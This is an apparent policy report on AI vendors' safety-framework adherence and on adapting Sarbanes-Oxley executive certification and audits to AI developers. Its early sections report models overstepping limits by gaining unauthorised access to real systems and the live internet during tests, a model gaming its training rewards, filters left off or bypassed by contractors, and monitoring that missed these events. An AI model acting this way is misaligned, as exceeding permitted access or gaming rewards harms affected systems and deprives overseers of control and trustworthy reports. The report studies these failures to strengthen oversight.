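The August report also disclosed a failure that the first Risk Report, published in February, had missed. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), software that blocks help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test Anthropic's models. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access.

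A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging, so the traffic never reached reviewers. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated people the filters are meant to stop. In October 2024, Anthropic had described a plan to vet partners closely before relaxing safeguards for them, though it called the plan non-binding.

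Anthropic then used one of its own models, Claude Sonnet 5, to check every message that people had sent in the old conversations. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which contractors tried to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen exercise transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but found a handful of conversations that could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

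The result is only partly reassuring, because the search would have missed any harmful conversation that the model failed to flag, and Anthropic did the checking itself. Anthropic acknowledged that the discovery suggested an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

Whether the gap was a deviation depends on the policy in force at the time. Version 2.2 applied for most of the eleven months and version 3.0 or 3.1 for the rest. If those versions required the filters on every route to the models, the gap was a deviation. If they allowed exceptions for trusted users, Anthropic would have to explain why it trusted people their vendors had barely screened.

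The February report rated the risk from Anthropic's models "very low" while the filters were still off. In August, Anthropic said the February report had not considered the contractor platforms and corrected its rating to "low". An agency that relied on the first rating got the correction about six months later. A notice in April, when the gap closed, would have reached the agency at least 106 days before the August report.

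Outside review did not help, because it covered automated AI research, not filters for biological weapons. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR had no issue with how Anthropic presented the evidence in that section of the February report, but thought the argument overlooked the chance that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that auditors should examine a company's practices as a whole, including its internal use of models, because a check on one part can lead to the wrong conclusion about the rest. It defines four levels of assurance. Auditors rely more on what the company gives them at the lower levels, and can rule out serious deception only at the highest. The contractor gap suggests that honest oversights are a problem too, since an auditor who checked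 only the risks listed in the February report would have missed a platform that the company had left off the list.

They also recommend that an audit finding lapse automatically when an assumption behind it no longer holds. Under that rule, the "very low" rating would have lapsed in April, when Anthropic had reason to know that filters it had assumed were active were not running.

In May 2026, between the two reports, Anthropic also narrowed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The threshold used to cover models that could "significantly help" people trying to make such weapons, and now covers only those that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic's models might well have met the old threshold, since the later report concludes, according to The Next Web, that they may give relevant threat actors significant uplift but do not meet the new one.

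The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts that developers must sometimes relax their rules, but thinks the bar for doing so should be much higher when a rule is about to apply. He now expects companies to adjust a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. Even so, his view of Anthropic improved moderately because it had disclosed alarming things it could have kept to itself, though this assumes the company did not leave out the worst.

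Anthropic tested the draft for omissions by giving its Mythos 5 model access to internal messages, documents and code and having it review the section on misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions. The 24-minute review criticised the section as more reassuring in one place than the full record supported. It also criticised Anthropic for redacting an informative incident that it could have described in general terms. Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair. The model's access to internal records let it identify an omission that no outside reader could have seen, though a developer's own model is not an independent reviewer.

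### Incidents that the frameworks did not cover

The most serious events of 2026 fit the definition of a deviation less well. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards by design, but an outside company's test environment had an internet connection it should not have had.

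A follow-up letter from the office of Rep. Casar of Texas dates the earliest incident to April 2026 and says it went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The letter concludes that nothing in Anthropic's response suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

The company's later account largely supports that criticism. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) says Anthropic's monitoring had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. Anthropic had watched some high-risk tests as they ran, but had generally only checked a sample of records afterwards. In a separate follow-up, it acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not warned of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests aimed at the behaviour, including a deliberately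 misconfigured hacking exercise with no permitted solution.

None of this clearly broke the Responsible Scaling Policy. Its current thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models in high-stakes settings and automated research, but have no separate category for cyberattacks. The incidents still led Anthropic to raise its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", though it argued that the evidence probably still supported "very low".

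The 31 August post has much of what a deviation notice should contain. Anthropic gave probable causes and described its interim measures, which included pausing outside cyber tests and, for several weeks, some higher-risk training. It also listed questions it had not answered, such as whether the models knew they had reached the real internet. But it gave few dates for the remaining fixes. Some training environments would stay paused until staff had reviewed them, and others were waiting for a monitoring tool that Anthropic planned to deploy "soon", so a contracting officer would have had no deadline to check in either case.

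The post also disclosed older problems. In February, Anthropic undid three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after the model began gaming its rewards. It later found that a fraction of training runs had accidentally trained on models' written reasoning, which it tries to avoid because this could teach a model to hide its thinking. In April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. Customers might reasonably have wanted to hear about the April freeze before the end of August, though they did not need to know about every training fault.

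Anthropic learned of another incident through an outside tip in April 2026. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an access key and had used its models outside their assigned work. For roughly two weeks, this included using Mythos Preview without its biological filters. Anthropic contained that model's exposure within 90 minutes of learning of it, and found that nobody had taken model weights or customer data. It published the incident about four months later, in the August report.

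Governments sometimes find such events themselves. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's own tests. The institute could see this because it was running the test. Most agencies that buy AI models cannot observe them this way and depend on the vendor to report such events.

The Australian Medicare case shows a risk of that dependence. It concerned access in June 2026 involving the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew of it in August, and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September. In October, the company admitted that its response had been poor.

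Even if OpenAI found out on the last day of August, it took ten days to notify the government, so the notice would have missed a 72-hour deadline like the one in GSA's data clause. At least 72 days passed between the access and the notice. During that time, Australian officials did not know that anything had happened, so they had no reason to check their records or restrict access.

The timeline doesn't show that OpenAI broke its safety framework. Access to a government system may be an incident even if the vendor missed no test or safeguard, so a contract that requires notice only of framework deviations might not cover it. An agency also needs the vendor to report incidents that affect the agency's systems, whether or not the framework mentions them.

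### Who found the problems, and how long disclosure took

| Case | How it came to light | Delay | Breach of a framework? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2024 shortfalls | Its own review after a year | Up to a year | Yes, by its own account |
| Google's model card | Outsiders could see it was missing | 22 days after public access | Broke voluntary promises, if experimental models count |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Watchdog's allegation | The dispute was over wording | Disputed |
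| Anthropic's contractor filters | Its own Risk Report | 15 months from the start; at least 106 days from the end | Depends on exceptions in the policy |
| Contractors' access key | Outside tip | About four months after the tip | Mainly a security incident |
| Anthropic's test incidents | Review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | Three months to detect the earliest; one week to disclose | Not clearly |
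| Australian Medicare | OpenAI told the government after learning of it | At least ten days after it knew | Not shown by the timeline |

Routine checks found few of these problems. A planned review found the 2024 shortfalls, but a tip, a competitor's disclosure and a watchdog revealed others. That supports letting outsiders, as well as the vendor's staff, report directly to the agency.

A notice deadline would have sped up some disclosures more than others. Anthropic disclosed its test incidents a week after it began looking, so a 72-hour deadline starting when it knew of them would have saved a few days at most. Better monitoring could have saved three months. After the contractor-filter gap closed, Anthropic took at least 106 days to publish, and a deadline would have removed most of that wait.

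Developers did not always name the affected models. Google's late model card and the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute each concerned one known product. Anthropic named Mythos Preview in the access-key case but did not say which model its late tests in 2024 involved. An agency that uses several models from one vendor cannot act on a disclosure that doesn't name the affected model.

It was even less clear who was personally responsible. Anthropic announced a new Responsible Scaling Officer in the same post in which it disclosed its 2024 shortfalls, but did not say which executive was responsible for them. By August 2026, its policy required two senior officers to approve each Risk Report. If the February report went through the same approval, the officers did not know about the contractor platforms when they approved a rating that the company later corrected. Their approval would have shown who was responsible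 for the report, but could not have made up for the missing information.

### Measuring kept promises across companies

Individual cases cannot show how often developers keep their promises, because they include only the failures that someone disclosed. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) grades 16 companies' public disclosures using a detailed scoring guide based on the eight commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023.

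OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Even a company with excellent security would score zero if it had published no description of it, because the study measures how much evidence of kept promises companies have made public. An agency could learn more from a register backed by internal records.

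Anthropic's reports would help its score in a study like this one, but they would add to its failures in a simple count. To compare vendors fairly, a buyer would have to run the same checks on all of them, including those that have reported nothing.

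## How Sarbanes-Oxley certification works and how it would transfer

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the executives who sign a company's financial reports to certify the facts in them. Some of what they certify is true only if they did certain work beforehand. The Act covers companies that file periodic reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), mostly those with publicly traded shares or bonds. Two senior officers approve Anthropic's Risk Reports, but they do not have to certify the facts in them.

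### What the officers certify under section 302

Section 302 applies to every annual and quarterly report. Each officer must state that they have reviewed the report and certify that, based on their knowledge, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact and omits no material fact whose absence would make it misleading (U.S. Code, 2010). The omission clause covers half-truths, so an officer who knew about the nine days could not certify a report stating only that Vendor A had completed its tests.

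The officers next certify that, based on their knowledge, the financial statements "fairly present in all material respects" the company's condition and results. A finance chief can therefore sign after a disastrous year if the accounts show the losses. Likewise, Vendor A's executive could honestly sign an adherence report after the company broke its promise, provided the register marked the promise as missed. By contrast, the signers of New York's cybersecurity certificate certify compliance itself.

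The clause on internal controls drops the words "based on knowledge". Internal controls are the procedures that keep a company's records and reports accurate. The officers certify four things about them:

- They are responsible for establishing and maintaining the controls.
- They designed the controls so that other people in the company bring them material information, particularly while the company is preparing the report.
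- They evaluated how well the controls work, as of a date within 90 days before the report.
- They presented their conclusions in the report.

Without this clause, executives would benefit from staying ignorant, because the knowledge qualifier lets someone who has asked no questions honestly say that they know of no errors. The clause also makes them say that they set up a system to tell them about errors, which such an executive can't honestly do.

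The gap left by the 90-day limit matters more for AI than for accounts. If Vendor A published its adherence report on 31 January, an evaluation dated 2 November would meet the limit, and the company could release a model in December without anyone evaluating the controls again. A contract should require an evaluation that covers every release in the period.

The officers must also certify that they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about all significant deficiencies in the controls, and about "any fraud, whether or not material" by managers or by employees with a significant role in the controls. The requirement to disclose fraud of any size would be worth copying. If someone at Vendor A changed a date in the test log by a single day, the outside reviewer should hear about it, because that person may have altered other dates. Finally, the officers indicate whether the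 controls have changed significantly since the evaluation, including any corrections.

The SEC put the section into effect in 2002 through its rule *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports*. GAO's *Securities and Exchange Commission*, a summary by Congress's audit office, explains that the rule also requires "disclosure controls and procedures" to ensure that a company records, processes and summarises the information its reports require. That information includes facts that never appear in the accounts, so securities law already requires such controls for more than financial data.

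### Criminal penalties under section 906

Section 906 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to sign another statement with each periodic report that contains financial statements. According to the U.S. Code, they certify that the report fully complies with the reporting requirements of securities law and fairly presents the company's finances. This statement omits the qualifier "based on my knowledge", but honest officers are protected because the crime requires that the officer knew the report fell short.

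An officer who knowingly signs a false certificate faces a fine of up to $1 million, up to 10 years in prison, or both. If the officer does so "willfully", the limits rise to $5 million and 20 years. The section does not define either term, but courts often take "willfully" to mean that the person knew the conduct was unlawful.

Suppose this section applied to adherence reports, and Vendor A's report listed the biological-risk tests as on time. A chief executive who signed because staff had assured them the report was accurate would not have committed the crime. A chief executive who signed despite having read the deviation notice of 6 March would have committed it, and might face the heavier penalty if they also knew that signing was illegal.

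Other sections reinforce the signed certification. Section 303 forbids officers, directors and people acting under their direction to fraudulently coerce, manipulate or mislead the auditor. Under section 304, if a company has to restate its accounts because of misconduct, the chief executive and chief financial officer must repay bonuses and share-sale profits from the 12 months after the accounts were first issued. The text doesn't require the misconduct to be their own.

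An agency cannot create a crime by contract, so it cannot copy section 906. It would have to rely on existing laws against false statements and false claims. It could copy part of section 304 by requiring the vendor to have a rule for recovering bonuses, although the vendor, not the agency, would receive the money.

### Controls and the auditor under section 404

Section 404 requires management to state in the annual report its responsibility for internal controls over financial reporting and to assess whether those controls were effective at the end of the financial year. According to the U.S. Code, the company's auditor then attests to that assessment in the same engagement as the audit of the accounts. Smaller public companies and some newer ones are exempt from the auditor's attestation.

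In 2020 the SEC extended that exemption to certain companies with low revenue (Federal Register, *Accelerated Filer and Large Accelerated Filer Definitions*, 2020). It also added a check box to the cover of the annual report to show whether the filing includes an auditor's attestation. Adherence reports could have the same box, so that a contracting officer would see immediately whether anyone outside the vendor had tested the contents.

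Assessing controls only at year end would work poorly for AI vendors. Vendor A fixed its launch tool by 31 March, so it could truthfully report effective controls on 31 December. Year-end assessment is often reasonable in accounting, because the annual accounts are right if staff correct a March error before the year ends. But fixing the launch tool could not undo the nine days in which people used Vendor A's model before the tests ended. Management's assessment should therefore cover the whole year.

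A serious enough flaw in the controls is a "material weakness". The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the Act created to oversee auditors, defines this as one or more deficiencies that leave "a reasonable possibility" that a material misstatement will not be prevented or detected (quoted in CFGI's *CFO's Guide to Significant Deficiencies and Material Weaknesses*). Because the definition depends on what could happen, a company can have a material weakness even if its accounts are correct. At Vendor A, one release manager could override the launch tool alone. That weakness existed at every release until the company required a second approver, even when the tests finished on time.

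O'Reilly's *AU-C 265 Communicating Internal Control Related Matters Identified in an Audit*, a guide to auditing standards, separates deficiencies in design from deficiencies in operation. If Vendor A built the tool to accept one manager's override, the design was deficient, because a model could be released untested even when the tool worked as intended. If the tool already required two approvals and the manager used a colleague's login, the design was sound but its operation was deficient. Adding a second approver fixes only the design deficiency, so the agency needs to know which kind Vendor A had.

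According to FindLaw, an auditor who finds a material weakness cannot give a clean opinion on the controls. *AS 2201*, the PCAOB's current auditing standard, directs auditors to give the riskiest areas the most attention and lets them skip controls whose failure could not reasonably lead to a material misstatement. A reviewer who applied this approach at Vendor A would examine the override first and might never test the control that produces change logs.

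Reporting on controls also partly answers an Accounting Today column's objection that the FRONTIER Act responds to problems only after someone discovers them. If management had to assess the launch tool, it would have to report that one person could override the tool, even if nobody ever had.

### Sub-certification

A chief executive cannot personally check 40 commitments, so the executive's signature depends on signatures from other people. Section 302 requires officers to design controls that bring them information from others. Companies commonly meet that duty in part through sub-certification, in which managers sign statements about their own areas before each report. Section 302 does not mention this practice.

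At Vendor A, the owner of each commitment would sign for that row of the register, department heads would sign for their owners' rows, and the certifying officers would sign for the whole register. How much the forms reveal depends on their questions. If the form asks the head of biological evaluation whether the team completed its tests for every release, they can truthfully answer yes. If it asks for the date each test ended, and the release manager's form asks for the date each model went live, anyone who compares the two forms will see the nine-day delay, which neither signer could hide without giving a false date.

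Managers can also fail to pass problems up to the certifying officers. If problems have to go through three managers and each passes on nine out of ten, about 73% reach the officers. Vendor A could avoid this by sending every exception unedited to the certifying officers as well as to the next manager.

Managers in the certification chain sign only for what they have been assigned, and better forms would not fix that. If nobody had been responsible for the biological filters on Anthropic's contractor platforms, a full set of signatures would not have revealed that the filters were off. A vendor should therefore also collect a statement for each system, in which whoever runs it reports which safeguards were on and when.

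If a report turns out to be wrong, the executive who signed it can cite sub-certifications in their defense, but this is fair only if the executive had no reason to doubt them. If a manager certifies that all tests were on time and an employee has complained through the internal channel that some were late, the executive should have to resolve the conflict before signing.

### The Act applied to a safety framework

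| Sarbanes-Oxley | Counterpart for a safety framework | At Vendor A |
|---|---|---|
| Financial statements fairly present the company's results (302) | The adherence report fairly presents whether the company kept each commitment | The register marks the biological-risk tests "missed" |
| No untrue or misleading statement (302) | The same words, applied to the whole report | The report cannot say "completed" without the dates |
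| Internal controls that keep officers informed (302) | Safety controls, plus procedures that report test dates, waivers and overrides to the officers | Launch tool; override records |
| Evaluation within 90 days before the report (302) | Evaluation of every release in the period | All six releases |
| Officers tell auditors and the audit committee about deficiencies and fraud (302) | Officers tell the outside reviewer and the board about weak safety controls and any concealment | The single-person override; any altered log |
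| Officers indicate changes in controls (302) | Changes to controls and to the framework's wording | Second approver from 31 March |
| Management's assessment at year end (404) | Management's assessment for the whole year | A material weakness until 31 March |
| Auditor's attestation (404) | Outside reviewer's opinion on the controls and the report | Comparison of the test log with the release record |
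| No misleading the auditor (303) | No misleading the outside reviewer | Complete logs, with no selection by the vendor |
| Repayment of bonuses after a restatement caused by misconduct (304) | Repayment after the vendor corrects an adherence report that misconduct made false | Nothing to repay if the report names the late tests |
| Immediate disclosure of changes to or waivers of the finance officers' ethics code (406) | Immediate disclosure of changes to or waivers of the framework | Notice before any release under a waiver |
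| Criminal penalties (906) | None by contract; existing laws on false statements | Depends on what the officers knew |

The row on section 406 covers a rule that most safety frameworks lack. Under that section, a company may excuse its finance chief from its ethics code but must tell investors immediately. An agency could let AI vendors waive parts of their frameworks if they disclosed each waiver just as quickly.

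A certificate for Vendor A might read as follows:

> **Certificate of adherence: Vendor A, year ended 31 December**
>
> 1. I have read the adherence report, including the register of all 40 commitments in our safety framework.
> 2. Vendor A missed two commitments. It released a model on 4 March, nine days before completing its biological-risk tests, and it published a change log 11 days late.
> 3. I know of no other deviation and no false or missing fact that makes the report misleading. Before signing, I took the steps listed in the annex.
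> 4. I am responsible for the controls that prevent a release until testing ends. Until 31 March, one manager could override them alone, which I consider a material weakness. Two people must now approve any override, and internal audit has tested the change.
> 5. I have told the board and our outside reviewer about every significant weakness in these controls and about any attempt to hide a deviation, however small.
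> 6. This certificate does not address whether the framework is adequate.
>
> Signed separately by the chief executive and the head of safety.

A contracting officer who reads only this page will learn about the late tests. Vendor A's lawyers will probably object most to the words "material weakness", because that label could give the agency a reason to end the contract. The contract can address this concern by stating that reporting a weakness is not in itself an admission of breach, as the air-permit rules do for deviations.

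### Who should sign

Sarbanes-Oxley requires signatures from the chief financial officer, who knows the accounts, and the chief executive, who has authority over everyone who contributes to them. At an AI developer, the head of safety knows what the tests found, but the chief executive can hold back a launch.

The chief executive and the head of safety should both sign the whole certificate. If only the head of safety signed, that person would answer for release decisions that someone else could impose, and a company in trouble could replace the signer and change nothing else. If only the chief executive signed, the signer would have the most power but perhaps the least knowledge of the tests. If the head of safety vouched only for testing and the chief executive only for releases, neither would vouch that the tests came before the releases, which is the promise Vendor A broke.

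The contract should also require the vendor to tell the agency if either officer declines to sign or leaves during the year. A refusal may be the clearest warning the agency gets. An officer who leaves partway through the year can sign for the months they served.

Anthropic's 2025 *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, a two-page outline for legislation, would require each large developer to name a "primarily responsible corporate officer" for complying with its safety framework and carrying it out. The developer would certify its compliance on a public website and, before deploying a frontier model, separately confirm that it had implemented the framework. The proposal would ban intentionally false or materially misleading statements about compliance and let an attorney general seek civil penalties.

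The confirmation before deployment would help an agency more than any yearly certificate. Vendor A still had two tests running on 4 March, so it would have had to delay the release or make a false statement. But the company issues the certificate, and the proposal does not require the named officer to sign anything. The proposal also gives developers 30 days to cure a violation. Vendor A finished its tests in nine days, so it would probably avoid a penalty for releasing the model early. The outline does not explain whether a developer could also cure a false confirmation.

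The preprint *Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* (2026) argues for personal liability. It compares the AI industry with the conditions that led to the accounting scandals, when companies reported on themselves and outsiders could not check the reports. It proposes the Act's main parts: personal certification, independent audits, an oversight body and internal controls. The certification would cover more than Vendor A's, because the preprint is also concerned with whether developers' claims about capability are true and whether a model is appropriate to deploy. Officers would then be vouching for adequacy without an agreed standard for judging it. An agency that wants a certificate soon would do better to start with adherence to the vendor's safety framework.

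The preprint also proposes prohibiting companies from shifting responsibility for harm onto AI systems by treating them as legal persons. A similar rule makes sense for certificates, so that the officers who sign are still accountable for anything an AI reviewer misses. Anthropic had one of its models review a draft section of its August Risk Report, and other developers may do the same.

### What "to my knowledge" should require

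The phrase should apply to only part of the certificate. Vendor A's test and release dates are in its records, so the officers can state them without qualification. If a date turns out to be wrong because of a clerical error, the vendor should correct it, and the officers should face penalties only if they knew it was wrong, as under section 906.

Nobody can be certain that a list of deviations is complete, so paragraph 3 of the specimen does need the qualifier. The contract should then define what the officers must do before using it. The air-permit rules require "reasonable inquiry", which is the right idea but leaves room for argument afterwards. For Vendor A, the annex could list these steps:

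- Read the sub-certifications and resolve any that conflict.
- Have someone outside the release team compare test and release dates for every release.
- Ask internal audit for its open findings.
- Read the employee reports that the company received during the period.

California already requires large developers to share employee reports with their officers every quarter, so the last step would add little work. None of the steps requires the chief executive to read a test log. An officer who skipped a step would have made a false statement in paragraph 3 even if the list of deviations was complete, and the agency could check for skipped steps without proving what the officer knew.

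Judgements need different wording in a certification. That a risk is "sufficiently minimized" is an opinion, and the officers can honestly certify that they hold it. They should also certify who made the decision, when and on what evidence, and whether anyone responsible for the tests disagreed.

### Internal audit

Internal audit is a team inside a company that checks its controls and reports directly to the board. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, found little evidence that internal or external assurance yet covered compliance with frontier safety frameworks. They argue that internal audit would help signatories of the EU code, which requires them to assign responsibility for this kind of assurance and report the results to the board.

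Audits can be done at three levels. Model-level audits check whether dangerous-capability tests and safeguards work. System-level audits cover access controls, logging and monitoring. Governance-level audits cover who decides what, including release gates and override controls. Governance-level audits cost the least, and they stay accurate longest because decision rights change slowly.

Vendor A's late tests were a governance failure, so a governance audit, the cheapest kind, is also the one most likely to have revealed that one person could override the launch tool. Auditors would also need system-level evidence, because they would have to rely on the logs. A governance audit alone can be misleading. Gomez and colleagues point out that in 2017 Equifax, the credit-reporting company, had risk registers and incident policies on paper but left known software flaws unpatched, and intruders exploited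 them.

If auditors cannot interview staff or see incident records and logs, Gomez and colleagues want them to offer only "limited assurance" and explain why. The certifying officers should repeat that limit in the certificate, because otherwise the agency will think their signature offers more assurance than the work behind it supports.

Annual audits are the professional norm for high-risk areas, but Gomez and colleagues put the interval between major model releases at roughly 110 days, so one audit a year would cover about three releases. They recommend adding unscheduled reviews that take six to eight weeks. If Vendor A had begun one when it sent its notice on 6 March, it would have had the results by 1 May, long before anyone signed the annual certificate.

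They favour an in-house chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists, which keeps the most sensitive material inside the company. They warn against letting staff audit controls that they recently helped design. Similarly, if the chief audit executive reported to the chief executive who signs the certificate, the signer could influence the evidence behind it.

### Outside assurance

Outside reviews also vary in how much a signing executive can rely on them. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain. The third column applies the levels to Vendor A.

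| Level | Auditor's work | Likely finding about the late tests | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months on one system, with company documents and some interviews | The delay, only if the company's documents show it | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months of work, with decision records, samples of test logs and wider interviews | The delay, if the March release is in the sample | $1 million or more |
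| AAL-3 | Several years of oversight, with reviews of major decisions as they happen | The override, at about the time it happened | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous checks that assume the company may cheat | The override, even if staff altered the log | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, auditors take the company's formal statements largely at face value. If Vendor A's officers relied on an AAL-1 audit based on statements from Vendor A's staff, they would be relying indirectly on their own company. The contracting officer might then count the audit and the officers' certification as two independent assurances when there was only one.

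AAL-2 avoids that circularity because the auditors draw their conclusions mainly from evidence they gathered themselves. Brundage and colleagues' example of a typical AAL-2 conclusion is that the auditors "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment", which is almost exactly what the agency needs to know about Vendor A. The auditors still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them and that their sample is representative.

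In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought that AAL-1 was already possible and that AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year. They thought that, with heavy investment, AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal only for the most advanced developers. For now, a certificate should state the level of the review behind it and which releases that review covered. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to draw a negative conclusion if a vendor refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. An officer should not be able to cite a review if the reviewers could not see the release record.

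### Where the analogy is weak

Under Sarbanes-Oxley, as set out in the U.S. Code, auditors check whether a company's controls let it prepare financial statements that follow generally accepted accounting principles. When a finance chief certifies that the accounts "fairly present" the results, much of the phrase's meaning comes from those principles. Safety frameworks have no shared standard like this, so two chief executives could sign identical certificates even if their companies had made promises of very different strength.

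Accountants can also measure a misstatement in money, and an auditor might start from a rule of thumb such as 5% of pre-tax profit to decide whether it is material. There is no common unit for comparing nine days of unfinished biological tests with a week of missing security logs, so the officers would have to rely on the contract's schedule of reportable deviations to decide what is material.

The audit profession took time to develop, and its standard opinions took shape after the crash of 1929, according to Accounting Today's *The profession that could fix AI governance hasn't been asked*. An auditor can give a clean opinion, qualify it with an exception, issue an adverse one or decline to give any. These four options would suit adherence reports well, and Vendor A would probably get a qualified opinion naming the biological-risk tests as the exception. But AI reviewers have no shared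 standard for choosing between them, and no body with the PCAOB's powers inspects their work. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. A commentary in Fortune (2026) supports the FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers, arguing that public companies do not decide whether their own accounts deserve a clean audit. That is a good argument for outside review, but the bill would have to pass, and the verifiers would have to gain experience, before an executive could rely on them as a finance chief relies on an auditor.

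Financial accounts also rely heavily on judgement. A bank has to estimate how many of its loans will go bad. Its auditors can later compare that estimate with the actual defaults, which will eventually expose a finance chief who is always too optimistic. Safety judgements can seldom be checked this way. If nobody uses Vendor A's model to make a weapon, the safeguards may have been strong, or no one capable may have tried. Officers can therefore be wrong for years about whether a risk is "sufficiently minimized" without learning it, which is another reason to have them certify how they reached the judgement.

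The signature requirement also doesn't cover many AI developers, because they do not file periodic reports with the SEC. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) calls on Congress to reverse changes from the JOBS Act of 2012 that let large private firms avoid public reporting. It would focus disclosure on the material impacts of AI rather than on abstract capabilities. That focus would probably miss Vendor A, because its late tests may have had no impact.

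When a developer files with the SEC, its officers already certify the whole report, so a false claim in it about following a safety framework could make their certificate false too. But the claim would have to be material to investors. Nine days of unfinished tests would probably not change anyone's decision to buy shares in a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, even though the agency using the model might have gone back to the previous version that same day.

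## Evidence on whether personal certification improves reporting

Requiring an executive to sign a company's reports could improve them in three ways. Fear of punishment might deter the executive from signing a false statement, or lead them to have staff check the facts more carefully first. The signature might also settle in advance who is accountable if the report turns out to be wrong. The evidence is fairly good for settling accountability, weaker for better checking, and weakest for deterrence. Nearly all of it comes from financial reporting, because no law yet requires an AI developer's executive to sign a certificate like Vendor A's.

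### What investors made of the first certificates

In June 2002, shortly before Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the SEC ordered the chief executives and chief financial officers of 947 companies with annual revenue above $1.2 billion to certify their latest accounts under oath. Those who could not had to explain why, also under oath. The deadline for 688 of the companies was 14 August. If investors learned anything new from the certifications, share prices should have moved when the companies filed them.

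Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, found no unusual stock returns, relative to what each company's past relationship with the market would predict, either for companies that certified their earnings or for those that failed to. Trading volume and volatility did not change significantly either.

More than 95% of the companies signed on time, and the rest were bankrupt or in well-publicised accounting trouble. Yeager (2007), in *FSU researcher*, quotes Haslem as saying that the market "had already sorted out which were good or bad". When nearly every company can sign a certificate, it is informative only if the few refusals are surprising, and these refusals were expected.

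*CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2006) reports that companies that certified by the same order's deadline had, on average, higher stock returns than expected. The gap between dealers' buying and selling prices also narrowed, which suggests that dealers worried less about trading with someone better informed. The returns were higher for companies under investigation and for clients of Andersen, Enron's auditor.

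Hirtle (2003), in *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*, studied 40 banking groups and estimated stock price gains of 0.85% to 1%. Outsiders find it hard to value a bank's loans, and the gains were larger at banks that were harder to assess. Only the banks that certified at least five days early had significant gains on the day they certified. Hirtle's estimate of the total gain therefore assumes that the first few certificates reassured investors about all the banks, which is plausible but hard to test.

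These studies disagree about the average company, but both positive results are strongest where outsiders had the most reason for doubt. An agency buying an AI model is in a similar position to the banks' investors because it cannot see the test log, so a certificate might reassure it more than it reassured an ordinary manufacturer's shareholders.

Share prices show what investors believed, but they don't establish whether the agency should feel reassured, because a false certificate can reassure people as well as a true one. The price reactions also can't show whether executives prepared later reports more carefully, because the order covered accounts that companies had already written. The closest evidence on that is Hirtle's preliminary finding that analysts' forecasts of the banks' earnings varied less in the following year.

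Zhang and Wiersema (2009) found that the market reacted more favourably to certification when the chief executive owned more of the company's shares and sat on more outside boards. Investors seem to have given more weight to signers with more to lose. That is another reason for Vendor A's chief executive to sign alongside the head of safety.

*Do Ceo/Cfo Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting?* associates voluntary certification of company accounts with less earnings management, the practice of bending accounting choices to reach a desired profit. But this may be because the companies that volunteered were those with clean accounts, which had the least to fear from signing. In the theoretical model in *The Value of Mandatory Certification* (Jiang, Xin and Xiong, 2023), a manager who wants a high share price in the short term decides strategically whether to pay for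 certification unless the law requires it. If an agency made certification optional for AI vendors, the vendors that certified would probably be those that least needed to.

### How often companies admit weak controls

Section 404 reports allow a more direct test, because researchers can sometimes learn afterwards that a company's controls were weak when it called them effective. Rice and Weber (2011), in *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies that later restated their accounts and had weak controls at the time of the original error. Only 32.4% had reported a material weakness in the period when their accounts were wrong. That proportion fell over time.

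Section 302 required the chief executive and finance chief to certify these annual reports, so in about two cases out of three they signed a report that mentioned no problems. Certification may still have helped, since the share of reports that mentioned problems might have been only 10% without it. The sample can't settle this because it has no companies whose officers did not sign. But the result limits how much a buyer should infer from a signed report that mentions no problems.

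Most of the companies' auditors also failed to report the weaknesses. Companies were less likely to report them if they were large, needed outside capital, used one of the biggest audit firms or paid their auditor more for other work. Leading AI developers are also large and raise a great deal of money from investors. Companies were more likely to report weaknesses when auditors put in more effort or when the management or auditor had recently changed. A new executive has less reason to protect a predecessor's record, so an agency might learn most from the first certificate that a new officer signs.

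### What a clean report is worth

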